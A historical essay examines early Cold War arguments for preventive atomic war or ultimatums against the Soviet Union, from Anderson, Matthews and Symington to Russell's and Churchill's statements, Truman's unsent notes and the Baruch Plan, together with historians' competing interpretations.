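Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, one of the naval officers who worked with the board, was blunter in private. In April 1948 he wrote a classified memorandum to the Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy. Gentile reports that Ofstie had no problem with knocking "hell out of Moscow with atomic bombs" and wanted to use them on other cities and industrial areas too. He also hinted that he would launch a surprise attack with bacteria if there was evidence that the Soviets intended to use biological weapons. This condition for striking first was loose, because the Soviets could intend to use such weapons some day without preparing an attack. Gentile reads another part of the memorandum as strongly advocating a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. Nothing seems to have come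 of it. Eighteen months later, during the Navy's budget fight with the Air Force, Ofstie told Congress that the kind of strategic bombing the Air Force planned was morally wrong.

### Anderson's doctrine

Major General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force worked hardest on the idea of aggression. *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?* (Prebeck, 1993) treats an interview he gave on 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, as the start of the debate. Anderson said he could imagine preventing war the same way he could imagine keeping the Chase National Bank safe from robbery, by taking proper precautions. He described a group of "strategic thinkers" who would advise the president and Congress when a foreign country became a threat. The United States would tell that country to stop what it was doing, because Americans considered it an act of war. If it carried on, two groups of B-29s would hit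 it, and this "slap" was the form he thought future war should take.

This was an ultimatum, and Anderson saw little risk in it because he assumed that the other country would not fight back if struck. He was talking about a world in which the United States had enormous air power and everyone else had very little.

Anderson put the principle into an official publication in 1947. He was the main author of a report on the air war against Japan for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the government's study of what its wartime bombing had achieved. The report's closing advice for the future was that an enemy commits an overt act of war by building a force "intended for our eventual destruction", and that destroying that force before the enemy can use it is "defensive action and not aggression".

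In the same year, Anderson took over the new Air War College in Alabama, where the Air Force trained its senior officers. According to Gentile, he argued in his lectures that most of the bombers in a strategic attack on the United States would get through, so the only real defence was to destroy the enemy's capacity to produce air power. Prebeck says that none of Anderson's recorded lectures dealt with preventive war. Both accounts can be right, because Anderson taught his students that they had to destroy the enemy's bombers at the source and could leave them to work out when to attack.

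Other airmen made similar arguments in the Air Force's professional journal. One argued in 1947 for sending bombers on one-way missions over the Soviet Union, writing that "the best defense is the first offense in force." In 1948 Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wanted the public "enlightened" about atomic war so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack.

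Anderson denied that he favoured preventive war and even called it illogical. Prebeck finds this ironic, but it follows from Anderson's doctrine that an enemy commits an act of war by building bombers. By that definition, the enemy has started the war before any American takes off. Anderson could therefore keep to the strong American tradition of not attacking first.

### If preparing a force is aggression, who is innocent?

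In 1947 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its planners were drafting an air offensive against Soviet industry and cities. A Soviet general who read Anderson's report could have concluded that the United States had committed an overt act of war and that a Soviet attack on American bomber bases would be defensive.

Anderson's answer would have to rest on the word "intended". He could say that American forces were meant for use only if the Soviets attacked, while Soviet forces were meant for conquest. But the Soviets made the reverse claim, and the doctrine offers no way to tell who was right. Officials who believed that the Soviet Union would attack once it was ready could call its bombers an act of war, but Kennan, who doubted it, could not. The redefinition therefore adds no support to the case for attacking, because it assumes the most disputed premise in that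 case, about what an armed Soviet Union would do.

Burnham had predicted that two frightened atomic powers would each want to strike first. If both adopted Anderson's rule, they would be at war from the day they started to arm, and each would be entitled to strike first in self-defence.

Timing is also a problem. Building a nuclear force takes years, from mining the uranium to training the bomber crews. An attacker would like to strike early, when there are only a few plants to destroy, but the evidence of hostile intent is weakest then, because a country might want a reactor or a few bombs for many reasons. By the time the evidence is good, the country has a force that can hit back.

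The Bikini board was addressing a real problem. A country that waits for the first bomb to fall may lose its cities, its government and its ability to retaliate all at once, so a rule that counts only the first explosion as aggression is too strict for atomic weapons. But the government could have relaxed the rule just enough to allow ordinary preemption, meaning a strike against an attack that is visibly being prepared. The law of self-defence already had some room for this.

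Another remedy was to make bomb plants illegal for everyone, so that a country could be punished for building one whatever its intentions. Baruch's plan was meant to end in such a ban. After the talks failed, the people who wanted to treat Soviet bomb-making as aggression were in effect proposing to enforce a ban that the United States did not accept for itself. They could reply that the two countries were different, and that American bombs threatened nobody who kept the peace. Many people outside the United States believed this too, but it became harder to believe after 25 August 1950, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace.

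### Matthews and Anderson go public

On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews spoke at the 150th anniversary of the Boston naval shipyard. Matthews was an Omaha lawyer whom Truman had appointed the year before. He said that Americans should be willing to do whatever peace required, including "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He said Communists were bound to call this imperialist aggression, a slander Americans could accept "with complacency". Such a war would make the country "an initiator of a war of aggression", which he called a new role for a true democracy, but he said it would also earn Americans a proud title as "the first aggressors for peace".

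Matthews found a precedent in the American Revolution. According to *What Are We Waiting For?*, a study of the controversy, he told the shipyard audience that the patriots had become "aggressors for freedom" by starting a war with Britain. He praised them for breaking the peace "in a most holy cause". The comparison is poor because the colonists fought to stop another country from governing them, while Matthews wanted to compel another country to cooperate.

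Matthews gave no date for his war and did not say what cooperation would be enough to avoid it, so his speech expressed a willingness to start a war more than it proposed one. Still, nobody in the cabinet had gone so far in public. Anderson had tried to show that an American first strike would not be aggression, while Matthews more candidly accepted that it would be and recommended it anyway.

The administration disowned the speech the next day, and Truman called Matthews to rebuke him, but some still suspected that Matthews had not been speaking only for himself. On 1 September Hanson Baldwin, the military correspondent of the New York Times, wrote that the speech was "clearly a trial balloon". Baldwin said that Matthews was always open to suggestion from his superiors, and that the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, had been promoting the same doctrine in private conversations around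 Washington. Baldwin was well connected, but his conclusion was an inference, not proof. Truman forced Johnson out later in September, but he had several other reasons, including Johnson's feud with the Secretary of State.

Prebeck argues that American military leaders knew they could not carry out a preventive war, so their talk of one must have been psychological warfare, meant to make Moscow think twice about widening the war in Korea. He admits it is puzzling that the Air Force had no part in promoting the idea. A bigger problem is that a government does not usually disown a threat within a day if it wants its enemy to believe it. A simpler explanation is that some of these men meant what they said.

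Within the week, on 30 August, Allen Rankin, a columnist for the Air War College's local newspaper, the Montgomery Advertiser, came to General Anderson's quarters with an advance copy of an article by the Washington columnist Drew Pearson. In it, Pearson accused Anderson of running a deliberate programme to indoctrinate his students with the idea of an immediate attack on Russia. Anderson refused to reply to Pearson, but he invited Rankin in and explained his views on preventive war and strategy off the record.

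The Advertiser printed excerpts on its front page on 1 September. Anderson said that if he were given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." He thought that when he went up to Christ, he could explain why he had wanted to do it now, before it was too late, by saying that he had saved civilisation.

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, relieved Anderson of his command the same day. Anderson tried to limit the damage, but most newspapers ignored him. The Associated Press reported on 2 September that the administration clearly meant to "squelch all official talk" of preventive war.

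Matthews kept his post until the following summer, although he had said much the same thing to a larger audience. Anderson spoke after the president had made his view plain, and he was a serving officer with students to influence. His remarks were also more alarming, because he named targets and asked for the order to attack them, whereas Matthews had spoken only of being willing to start a war.

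Anderson was dismissed for raising preventive war in a newspaper while Truman was trying to keep the fighting inside Korea. Others in the government shared his opinion, and officials could raise the subject in secret papers. The Joint Chiefs had sent the Bikini board's paragraphs to the White House less than three years earlier, and no one had lost a job over it. NSC 68 had listed war as one of four possible courses of action that spring, before rejecting it.

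Some readers did not believe the disavowal. *Call for U.S. aggression is an old story* (1950), in the left-wing New York weekly National Guardian, put "repudiating" in quotation marks. The same issue reprinted a wartime remark by the president of General Electric that the tendency to war was inevitable, although he had begun by saying that he was not proposing a doctrine of aggression. Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson on 2 September that the incident had put his view before the nation "in a much more forceful and commanding way" than would otherwise have been possible.

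### Symington's atomic warning

By January 1951 Chinese armies had driven the United Nations forces out of North Korea. In *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, Ojserkis calls this period perhaps the greatest American panic of the Cold War, rivalled only by the Cuban missile crisis. Several senators hinted that the government should at least consider using the atomic bomb.

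On 11 January Stuart Symington sent the National Security Council a paper titled *Recommended Policies and Actions in Light of the Grave World Situation*, which the council filed as NSC 100. Symington had been Secretary of the Air Force until the previous April and now chaired the National Security Resources Board, which planned for wartime mobilisation. He began by declaring that the United States was in a war of survival and was losing it. He wrote that the country's main advantage was the atomic bomb and the ability to deliver it, and that this advantage would shrink every week.

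Symington recommended two offensives. In Asia, the United Nations would pull its troops out of Korea and use the freed ships and aircraft to blockade China. American bombers would attack supply lines in China and Korea and, where the military thought it advisable, the industries in Manchuria that supported the war. The United States would also back anti-communist guerrillas in China. If the United Nations refused, the United States should act alone or with whatever allies it could find. Symington expected the British to be difficult.

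Symington proposed that the United States publicly announce, preferably through NATO, a list of areas where any further aggression would lead to the atomic bombardment of the Soviet Union itself. The warning would cover attacks by Soviet satellites as well as by Soviet troops. He thought it would deter Moscow and give Americans "a measure of moral freedom", which they lacked, to use the bomb without first suffering an atomic attack.

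Symington's warning was mostly deterrence rather than an ultimatum, because Moscow could avoid being bombed by staying where it was and restraining its allies. He saw it as an extension of the position in Berlin, where everyone already believed that a Soviet attack would mean general war.

But the reasons he gave for it were also reasons for a preventive war. By 1953, if not 1952, he expected the Soviets to have enough bombs and bombers to destroy most of the American ability to reply. "Who doubts any longer that the Soviets will attack when ready?" he asked. He argued that a thousand American bombs "in caves" would be useless if a hundred Soviet ones had already wrecked the means of delivering them. Someone who believed that deterrence would fail within two years, that the Soviets would then attack, and that the American advantage was shrinking would have very little reason to wait.

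Symington wrote that these facts "are not arguments in favor of" turning the present war into a general one to avoid ultimate defeat. He thought they only refuted the belief that the United States could put off a "political showdown" because time was on its side. The country would never have a better moment, he argued, to tell the Soviets its conditions for keeping the peace. He didn't say what should happen if Moscow refused them, and his argument contains no good reason for stopping at that point. He did concede that bombing alone could not win a war against the Soviet Union, and that obsolete aircraft and equipment shortages would weaken American long-range air power over the next eighteen months. These weaknesses may explain why he did not call for general war.

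The National Security Council discussed NSC 100 on 24 January. Truman referred it to the State and Defense Departments, which were already reviewing the country's strategy.

In a second paper, *Current History of National Planning Policy*, an undated memorandum of early 1951, Symington told Truman that containment had handed all the initiative to the Soviets. Beside the claim that the free world had let itself be put on the defensive everywhere, Truman wrote in the margin that this was not true and listed Berlin, Greece, Turkey and Korea as counterexamples. Further down, he wrote "bunk" several times and "drivel" once. At the end, he told "dear Stu" that this was "as big a lot of Top Secret malarky as I've ever read." He apparently never sent the annotated copy back.

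The memorandum also records a division within the government over the most important premise, that the Soviets would probably use their atomic strength once they had it. In the spring of 1950, while officials were working out what NSC 68 would require, the State Department and CIA representatives did not share others' conviction that this was so, though everyone agreed that nobody could be sure. Symington thought the invasion of South Korea had settled the argument. The invasion showed that Moscow would support a war by an ally when that looked useful, but it did not show that Moscow would start an atomic war with the United States.

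### The Air Force studies of 1953

Symington's deadline of 1952 passed without an attack, and the Air Force returned to the problem under Eisenhower. In August 1953, the month of the Soviet hydrogen test, an Air Force paper titled *The Coming National Crisis* warned that the United States was approaching a position it could not manage by military means. Before that happened, the paper argued, the country had to choose between leaving its future to the restraint of the Soviet leaders and being prepared for decisions that might involve general war. The paper did not quite propose preventive war, since it asked only for readiness to make a choice, but it described reliance on Soviet restraint in terms that few readers would have accepted.

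Meanwhile, Colonel Raymond Sleeper was developing a study called Project Control at the Air War College. He modeled it on how the British had policed Iraq between the world wars, largely by air, warning rebellious tribes and then bombing those that did not submit. Sleeper and his colleagues asked whether American air power could control the Soviet Union in a similar way. Their approach resembled Anderson's idea but was more detailed and had three stages: persuasion, pressure, and, if those failed, force.

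Unlike an Iraqi village, the Soviet Union could strike back. It had an air force, a huge army next door to Western Europe and, by then, over a hundred atomic bombs. When officials in Washington heard the results in 1954, Robert Bowie, who ran the State Department's planning staff, regarded the scheme as another version of preventive war. He was right, since it amounted to an ultimatum delivered in stages. The government did not adopt it.

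### Did preventive war shape American war plans?

Gentile argues that the idea of preventive war was widespread, not confined to a few indiscreet men, and that it influenced planning in the late 1940s, though it never became official policy. The introduction to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work similarly credits him with arguing that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had thought.

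To test Gentile's claim it helps to separate three things that both officers and historians tend to run together. A war plan sets out how to fight if war comes. A wish to strike first once war is certain is a wish for preemption. A proposal to start a war that might otherwise never happen is preventive war. What distinguishes them is the event that would set off the American attack:

| Proposal | When the United States would attack | What it amounts to |
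|---|---|---|
| Groves, 1946 | When a country it does not trust starts making atomic weapons | Starting a war |
| Bikini board, 1947 | Before a "potential enemy" can do significant damage | Preemption or starting a war, depending on how Congress defined "incipient attack" |
| Ofstie, 1948 | On evidence that the Soviets intended biological attack, and in another passage without any such condition | Both |
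| Anderson, 1945–50 | When an enemy builds a force meant to destroy it | Starting a war |
| Matthews, 1950 | When war is needed to "compel cooperation" | Starting a war |
| Symington, 1951 | When the Soviets or a satellite attack a listed area | Deterrence, with a wider war against China |
| *The Coming National Crisis*, 1953 | Not stated | Readiness for a choice |
| Project Control, 1953–54 | When the Soviets refuse American demands | Ultimatum |

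*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a paper written for the Defense Department, argues that academics also have trouble drawing these lines, and that the distinction owes less to analysis than to a moral preference for peace over war. The argument has some merit, because someone who is certain that war is coming will see any first strike as preemptive, even if the war is years away. It therefore matters what evidence the certainty rests on. Symington asked who could doubt that war was coming, but he had seen nothing comparable to an intelligence report that bombers were being loaded.

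Prebeck's use of opinion polls conflates the first use of atomic weapons with preventive war. He treats polls in which 70 percent of Americans favoured first use in August 1949, and 66 percent in February 1951, as evidence of support for preventive war. In September 1954, when Gallup asked whether the country should go to war with Russia now, while it had the advantage, 13 percent agreed and 76 percent disagreed. Prebeck concludes that opinion had changed significantly. It may have, but the earlier polls asked a different question. Someone could favour using the bomb first in a war the Soviets had started and still oppose starting a war.

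Gentile's case has a similar weakness. He defines preventive war as using strategic bombing against an enemy that seems to threaten the country, which could also describe preemption. Much of his evidence concerns the war plans, which relied on a quick atomic air offensive against Soviet industry. He uses them to argue against the historian Russell Weigley, who thought that American strategy turned to deterrence soon after 1945. He shows convincingly that the planners wanted to win a war and saw deterrence as a bonus.

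Planning to win a war quickly is different from planning to start one, and Gentile cites no plan in which the United States chooses when the war begins. In the early studies he describes, planners expected the Soviets to avoid a major war for several years, and to get into one only by miscalculating the risks. By 1948 the plans had American and British troops fighting their way back toward the Rhine. In both cases, the planners assumed that the war would begin with a Soviet move.

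He does have good evidence of a wish to strike early. In February 1947 the Joint Chiefs wrote that, if a surprise attack might leave no time to mobilise industry, it would be very important to recognise that "a war is practically at hand", because getting in early would bring military advantages. This falls in or near the middle category, since the Chiefs were assuming that war was coming anyway and considering who would move first.

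The political scientist Levy notes in *Preventive War* that most wars have several causes, so it is hard to say how strong the preventive motive must be before a war counts as preventive. He prefers to treat prevention as a strategy rather than a type of war. The same caution applies to war plans. Fear of a future Soviet arsenal clearly affected how American officers thought about defence, and it led the Bikini board and some airmen to want the rules about aggression rewritten. It is much harder to show that this fear determined the content of the plans, because officers who expected the Soviets to attack first would have needed the same bombers, bases and target list.

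That overlap also meant that a president who wanted to start a war in 1948 would have needed only an earlier date and an order, not a completely new plan. The Joint Chiefs had told Truman as much when they bracketed those paragraphs and left the decision to him.

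## Threatening war to gain concessions

A president who was unwilling to order an attack could still threaten one. Some who wanted to exploit the atomic monopoly hoped the United States would send Moscow an ultimatum, counting on the Soviet leaders to give in. The best known were Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill.

An American ultimatum could have worked only if Stalin chose to comply. He would have had to believe that the Americans would attack if he refused. He would have needed a demand he could meet without losing something he valued more than his cities, such as his hold on power. He would also have needed some assurance that complying would make him safe, because he would have had little reason to grant one demand if he expected another to follow soon.

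It is hard to satisfy all these conditions at once. A government that wants its rival to believe a threat has to look ready for war, even rather eager, but a rival who sees that eagerness will doubt that concessions can prevent an attack. Kennan raised a related problem in the 1947 article that made containment famous. He warned that threats could put the Kremlin in a position where "it cannot afford to yield", and he wanted American demands to let the Soviets comply without losing too much prestige. The philosopher Blitz quotes this warning in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* and regrets that Russell never answered it.

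### Russell's statements, 1945–1949

Russell was famous for opposing the First World War, but he had never thought all wars wrong, and he had supported the war against Hitler. He believed that only a world government with a monopoly of modern weapons could keep the peace, and by 1945 he saw Stalin's Soviet Union as the main obstacle to creating one.

On 1 September 1945, Bertrand Russell told his friend Gamel Brenan that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and "establish[ed] a world empire by means of the atomic bomb". He added that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

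Seven weeks later, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, Russell advocated something close to it. He proposed a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it still refused after time for "mature consideration", he wrote, war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find." Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds four conditions for such a war in the article. Peaceful persuasion must have failed, the war must be winnable without exhausting the winners, the world government must be democratic, and the aim must be a system that makes later wars less likely. Near the end of the article, Russell admitted that the scheme was utopian, since the Americans would also have to give up some sovereignty. As a fallback, he suggested that the United States keep its monopoly and protect any country that allied with it and agreed not to make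 bombs.

For the next two years he usually said in public that Moscow would give way. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that he could not really doubt the Russians would accept international control if someone put the case to them convincingly. In 1946 he compared yielding to Stalin with the appeasement of Hitler, which he had once supported and now regretted. In a 1947 speech he called it "highly probable" that the Soviets would back down if the rest of the world was prepared to fight over international control. On 3 December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong enough alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you," and that he was inclined to think Russia would acquiesce.

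He was gloomier in private. Nine days before that address, he wrote to Albert Einstein that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia.

After Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, Russell's public optimism also faded. In March he still recommended threatening war but offered "no opinion" on whether the threat would work. In April he listed six ways the conflict might end. Among those he thought at all likely, his first choice was an agreement to divide the world into two zones, and his second was an early war that America won. He ranked a Soviet victory above a draw because he thought a draw would probably lead to another war. He expected war because he doubted that anyone could persuade the Russians they would lose.

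In May 1948 Bertrand Russell wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, that a war with Russia would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but added, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worthwhile." He wrote that communism had to be "wiped out", and he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Blitz attributes the letter's tone to the Berlin blockade. The full blockade began only in late June, though the Soviets had been interfering with traffic to the city since the end of March.

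Russell got into trouble for a statement he made on 20 November 1948 at Westminster School in London. Someone asked what chance Britain would have of surviving another war. Russell replied that there were three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in". The West could fight before the Soviets had the bomb and win fairly quickly, fight afterwards and win after frightful carnage, or submit. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Another audience member asked how he knew the war would be short, and he answered that people who knew had told him so.

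The Communist Daily Worker ran the headline "Earl Russell Calls for Atom War", and the Observer's headline was almost as harsh. Nigel Lawson, the future Chancellor of the Exchequer, heard the talk as a schoolboy and decades later remembered it as a plain argument for an American attack. Blitz thinks that listeners like Lawson forgot the word "if", and also forgot that Russell had earlier said he hoped Western strength would convince the Russians they could not win a war.

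Russell returned to the threat once more on 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb but before he learned that the monopoly was over. He wrote in the New Leader that the West should insist on international control "even to the point of war, if necessary" while it still could.

### Denials and an admission

About a week after the Westminster talk, Russell wrote to the Observer that he had urged the democracies to be ready to use force if necessary and to make this perfectly clear to Russia, but had not urged immediate war. In his 1950 Nobel lecture, he joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should have to spend two hours a day with mechanical sharks.

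In 1951 Bertrand Russell told the New Statesman that he had once hoped threats might induce the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. Two years later he told the Nation that the story of his supporting "a preventive atom war" was "a Communist invention". In 1954 Marseille published Russell's letter.

In a BBC interview in March 1959, John Freeman asked Russell whether he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell answered. He said he had wanted to put great pressure on Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan, and had thought war might be necessary if the Soviets kept refusing. Freeman asked whether he would have used atomic bombs on the Russians if they had not given way. Russell said, "I should," adding that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

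In his autobiography, Russell wrote that he had forgotten making the suggestion until Marseille's letter came out, and he mentioned only two occasions, both in 1948. Lippincott, in *Russell's leviathan*, lists seven public statements between September 1945 and January 1948. Blitz thinks that Russell, worn down by years of misunderstanding, misdescribed his own record. Perkins suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the peace movement, confessed to the milder offence to distract from what he had told Marseille. Russell could easily have forgotten one private letter, but it is harder to believe that he forgot a campaign of more than two years, especially one he had described in print in 1951.

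### Three readings of Russell

Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, calls the Cavalcade article "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". He thinks the ultimatum barely changes this, because it required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that the Soviets would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept their socialism. Stalin would probably have seen the demand as more severe, since foreign inspectors would have had to travel freely in a police state that depended on secrecy.

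Perkins distinguishes unconditional calls for war from conditional ones, and asks whether the speaker expects the other side to comply. He thinks this expectation matters morally, because someone who expects compliance is not recommending what he believes will lead to war. He finds that Russell's public position from 1945 to 1947 was conditional and hopeful of compliance. Only the letter to Marseille recommended a threat that Russell expected to fail, and Perkins considers recommending such a threat about as bad as advocating war outright. The letter to Einstein complicates this account, because it suggests that Russell was less confident in December 1947 than he claimed in public.

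Blitz denies that Russell's policy was preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession. A prosecutor who asks for the death penalty after a conviction, by contrast, wants the execution. Blitz likens von Neumann to the prosecutor because von Neumann offered the Soviets no way to avoid being bombed.

Lackey's *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* (1996) describes a killer who has resolved to murder the next woman he meets in a pink polka dot dress. The killer is no less wicked because he thinks such dresses are rare. But the woman doesn't know the condition, and the killer doesn't want her to change her dress, whereas Russell wanted Moscow to know his condition and meet it. A robber who says "your money or your life" is a closer comparison to Russell's threat. The robber is guilty of murder if he shoots, but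 unlike Lackey's killer, he gives his victim a choice.

Lackey is more convincing about evidence. He argues that the real probability of war is what counts, and that anyone proposing to gamble with other people's lives has a duty to find out the odds. Russell had very little information about how Stalin would respond to a threat. He relied on unnamed experts for his claim that the war would be short, and they were wrong; the United States had a few dozen bombs at most.

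Russell preferred a settlement to a war, as Blitz says, but he meant that the West should attack if the Soviets refused international control, and he said so in 1959. Blitz omits this when he writes that Russell proposed that the West "conditionally threaten war" if they refused. Perkins objects in *Russell and Preventive War* that this wording sounds as though the worst the Soviets would have faced was a threat.

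### Does a threat commit anyone to war?

In principle, someone can recommend threatening war without recommending that the threat be carried out. Blitz cites the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that it can be right to threaten something that would be wrong to do, because the threat itself may produce the best result. On this view, Truman could have threatened war without intending to start one.

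But Russell could not have recommended a bluff in a magazine, because Soviet officials could have read it, so a public campaign for an ultimatum had to call for a real one. Lackey thinks Stalin would have believed the threat only if Truman had committed himself to it publicly and irrevocably, which left a choice between "ineffective bluffs" and "murderous commitments". That may be too strict, since a ruler might give way to a threat he only half believed, but Truman would still have had to decide what to do if Stalin refused.

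The invented numbers used earlier show why an ultimatum was more tempting than an attack. In that example, waiting had an expected loss of 30, and an attack with an even chance of disarming the Soviet Union had an expected loss of 35, so attacking was a mistake. If the United States instead sends an ultimatum and attacks only if Moscow refuses, the expected loss is (1 − s) × 35, where s is the chance that Moscow complies. This assumes that compliance removes the danger completely. The expected loss is then below 30 whenever s is more than one in seven. Someone who thought an attack unwise could therefore favour an ultimatum even if it had only a small chance of success.

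This result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the ultimatum does not weaken the attack, although a deadline would give the Soviets time to scatter their aircraft, hide equipment and move their army. If the chance of disarming them fell from 50 to 30 percent, the loss from war would rise to 45, and the ultimatum would need a one-in-three chance of compliance to be better than waiting. The second is that compliance makes everyone safe. If it left a 20 percent chance of a later war, because inspectors missed something or a resentful Moscow broke the agreement, the ultimatum would need a 60 percent chance of compliance. Russell might have thought compliance that likely in 1947, but by May 1948 he thought the Soviets would probably refuse, which made his ultimatum little more than a formality before a war.

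### Churchill's demands

Churchill, who led the opposition in Parliament after losing the 1945 election, wanted the Americans to keep their monopoly and use it to push the Red Army out of Eastern Europe. Russell wanted to use it to put all atomic weapons under a world authority, but Churchill thought it "criminal madness" to hand the secret of the bomb to the United Nations.

Churchill thought of using the bomb to threaten Stalin as soon as he learned about the first atomic test. In the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*, the historian Kevin Ruane quotes Field Marshal Alan Brooke's record of 23 July 1945, in which Churchill talked of telling Stalin that "we can just blot out Moscow" if he would not leave Eastern Europe.

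Churchill's most extreme remarks come to us second-hand. Maier (2014), in *Churchill urged US to 'wipe out' Moscow with A-bomb*, quotes Churchill's doctor, Lord Moran, who recorded him saying in 1946, "We ought not to wait until Russia is ready." Maier also found an FBI report of December 1947 about Styles Bridges, a Republican senator who had talked with Churchill that summer. According to Bridges, Churchill said that the president should declare Russia a danger to world peace and attack it, and that destroying the Kremlin with one bomb would make the rest of the country easy to handle. This was a proposal for preventive war, with no demand for Moscow to meet. But the report is weak evidence of Churchill's words, because Bridges was describing the conversation months later to an agent who had come about something else, and he hoped that the next president would do exactly what Churchill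 had suggested.

The evidence that Churchill wanted an ultimatum is better, because two men separately described hearing it from him. In November 1947 the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, wrote in his diary that Churchill wanted to tell Stalin to give up control of Eastern Europe or see Moscow and other cities destroyed. The following April, Churchill proposed narrower terms to Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London. The Soviets would have to leave Berlin and eastern Germany and withdraw to the Polish frontier, or "we will raze their cities". Churchill was sure that they would yield.

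Douglas (1948), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Under Secretary*, passed this on to Washington and mentioned its "practical infirmities". He agreed with Churchill that only a show of resolve would stop the Soviets. But Douglas thought a strong and united Western Europe might deter them even after they had the bomb, which Churchill denied.

Churchill was more careful in public. According to *Serious Drift*, a newspaper report of a Commons debate in January 1948, he argued that the best way to prevent war was to "bring the matter to a head" and reach a settlement before it was too late. On 9 October he told the Conservative conference at Llandudno that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement if it made its "just demands" before the Russians had atomic power too. The Times called the idea that the bomb would make Russia accept Western terms "dangerously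 simple".

Churchill's demands had also grown between April and October. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Churchill Speaks Out* (1948), he wanted the Soviets to withdraw to their own country, free eleven capitals and a million or more prisoners, and open their country to ordinary travel and trade. Only then would it be time "to raise the question" of putting the bomb away. A Soviet leader who had met the April terms could have expected the October demands next, with no promise that the bomb would be put away if he met those too.

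In the same speech, Churchill said that lifting the Iron Curtain would soon undermine the Soviet leaders' power. He may well have been right, but he gave no good reason why they would choose to endanger their own rule rather than call his bluff.

Churchill dropped the idea after the Soviet test. By February 1950 he was calling for "a parley at the summit", and he began to worry about how easily Soviet bombers could reach London.

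### Borden's ultimatum and Truman's notes

William Borden, a former bomber pilot who had studied law at Yale, put the choice more bluntly than Churchill did. In 1947 he and some fellow veterans wrote what they called the "Inflammatory Document", which urged the United States to send an atomic ultimatum. "Let Stalin decide," they wrote, "atomic war or atomic peace." The slogan makes the decision sound like Stalin's alone, but the Americans would have chosen the terms, set the deadline and dropped the bombs. The proposal did not harm Borden's career, and by 1949 he was running the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the atomic programme for Congress.

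Truman also drafted ultimatums, which he kept private. On 27 January 1952, when the Korean armistice talks were stalled, he wrote a note proposing to give Moscow ten days before the United States blockaded the Chinese coast and destroyed the military bases in Manchuria. If there was further interference, the United States would destroy whatever ports or cities it had to. "This means all out war," he wrote, and he listed the cities that would be destroyed, starting with Moscow and St Petersburg (then Leningrad). In a second note, on 18 May, he asked the Communists whether they wanted an end to the fighting or "China and Siberia destroyed".

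Truman sent neither note, and there is no sign that he asked anyone to prepare for what they described. He often wrote furious letters and put them away, as he did with his comments on Symington's memorandum. The notes are better evidence of his temper than of his policy, and he had publicly rejected preventive war in 1950. Still, they show that an ultimatum could appeal, at least briefly, to a president who knew what atomic bombs did to cities and could have ordered their use. When he wrote them, the monopoly had been over for more than two years, and the Soviets could have retaliated with atomic bombs of their own.

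### The Baruch Plan as a test of leverage

The United States negotiated with Stalin for four years while it alone had the bomb, but it never sent him an atomic ultimatum. The Baruch Plan was its most direct attempt to use the monopoly to secure a lasting agreement.

Baruch added penalties to an earlier American proposal that had relied mainly on inspection and international ownership. He wanted swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the rules, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. Punishing a great power for building bombs would in practice have meant war, so a country that signed would have been accepting a standing threat of force against itself. But the plan set no deadline and no penalty for refusing to sign, so it was not an ultimatum.

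The Baruch Plan also gave Stalin little assurance. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working, and in the meantime the Soviets would have had to reveal their uranium deposits and laboratories. Washington had a good reason for this sequence, since destroying its bombs first would have meant trusting Stalin not to build any in secret. But the sequence required Stalin to trust the Americans, and the majority in the Security Council usually voted with them.

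The United Nations commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviets made new proposals the following June. Hansard's *HC Deb 07 April 1948 vol 449 cc143-5* (1948) records that the British Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the Commons in April 1948 that Britain and its partners considered these proposals inadequate. The atomic monopoly had helped the Americans win the commission's approval but had not secured Soviet agreement.

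Russell proposed adding the threat of war that the plan lacked. This would have made refusal more dangerous but would not have eased Stalin's suspicion that the plan was meant to keep the Soviet Union permanently inferior.

### Eastern Europe and the Soviet bomb

American hopes of using the atomic bomb as quiet leverage suffered an early setback in September 1945, when the foreign ministers met in London to discuss the peace treaties. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and he joked to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, about having one in his hip pocket. But according to Holloway, the Soviets took a tougher line than before, under a policy Stalin called "tenacity and steadfastness". Stalin feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure.

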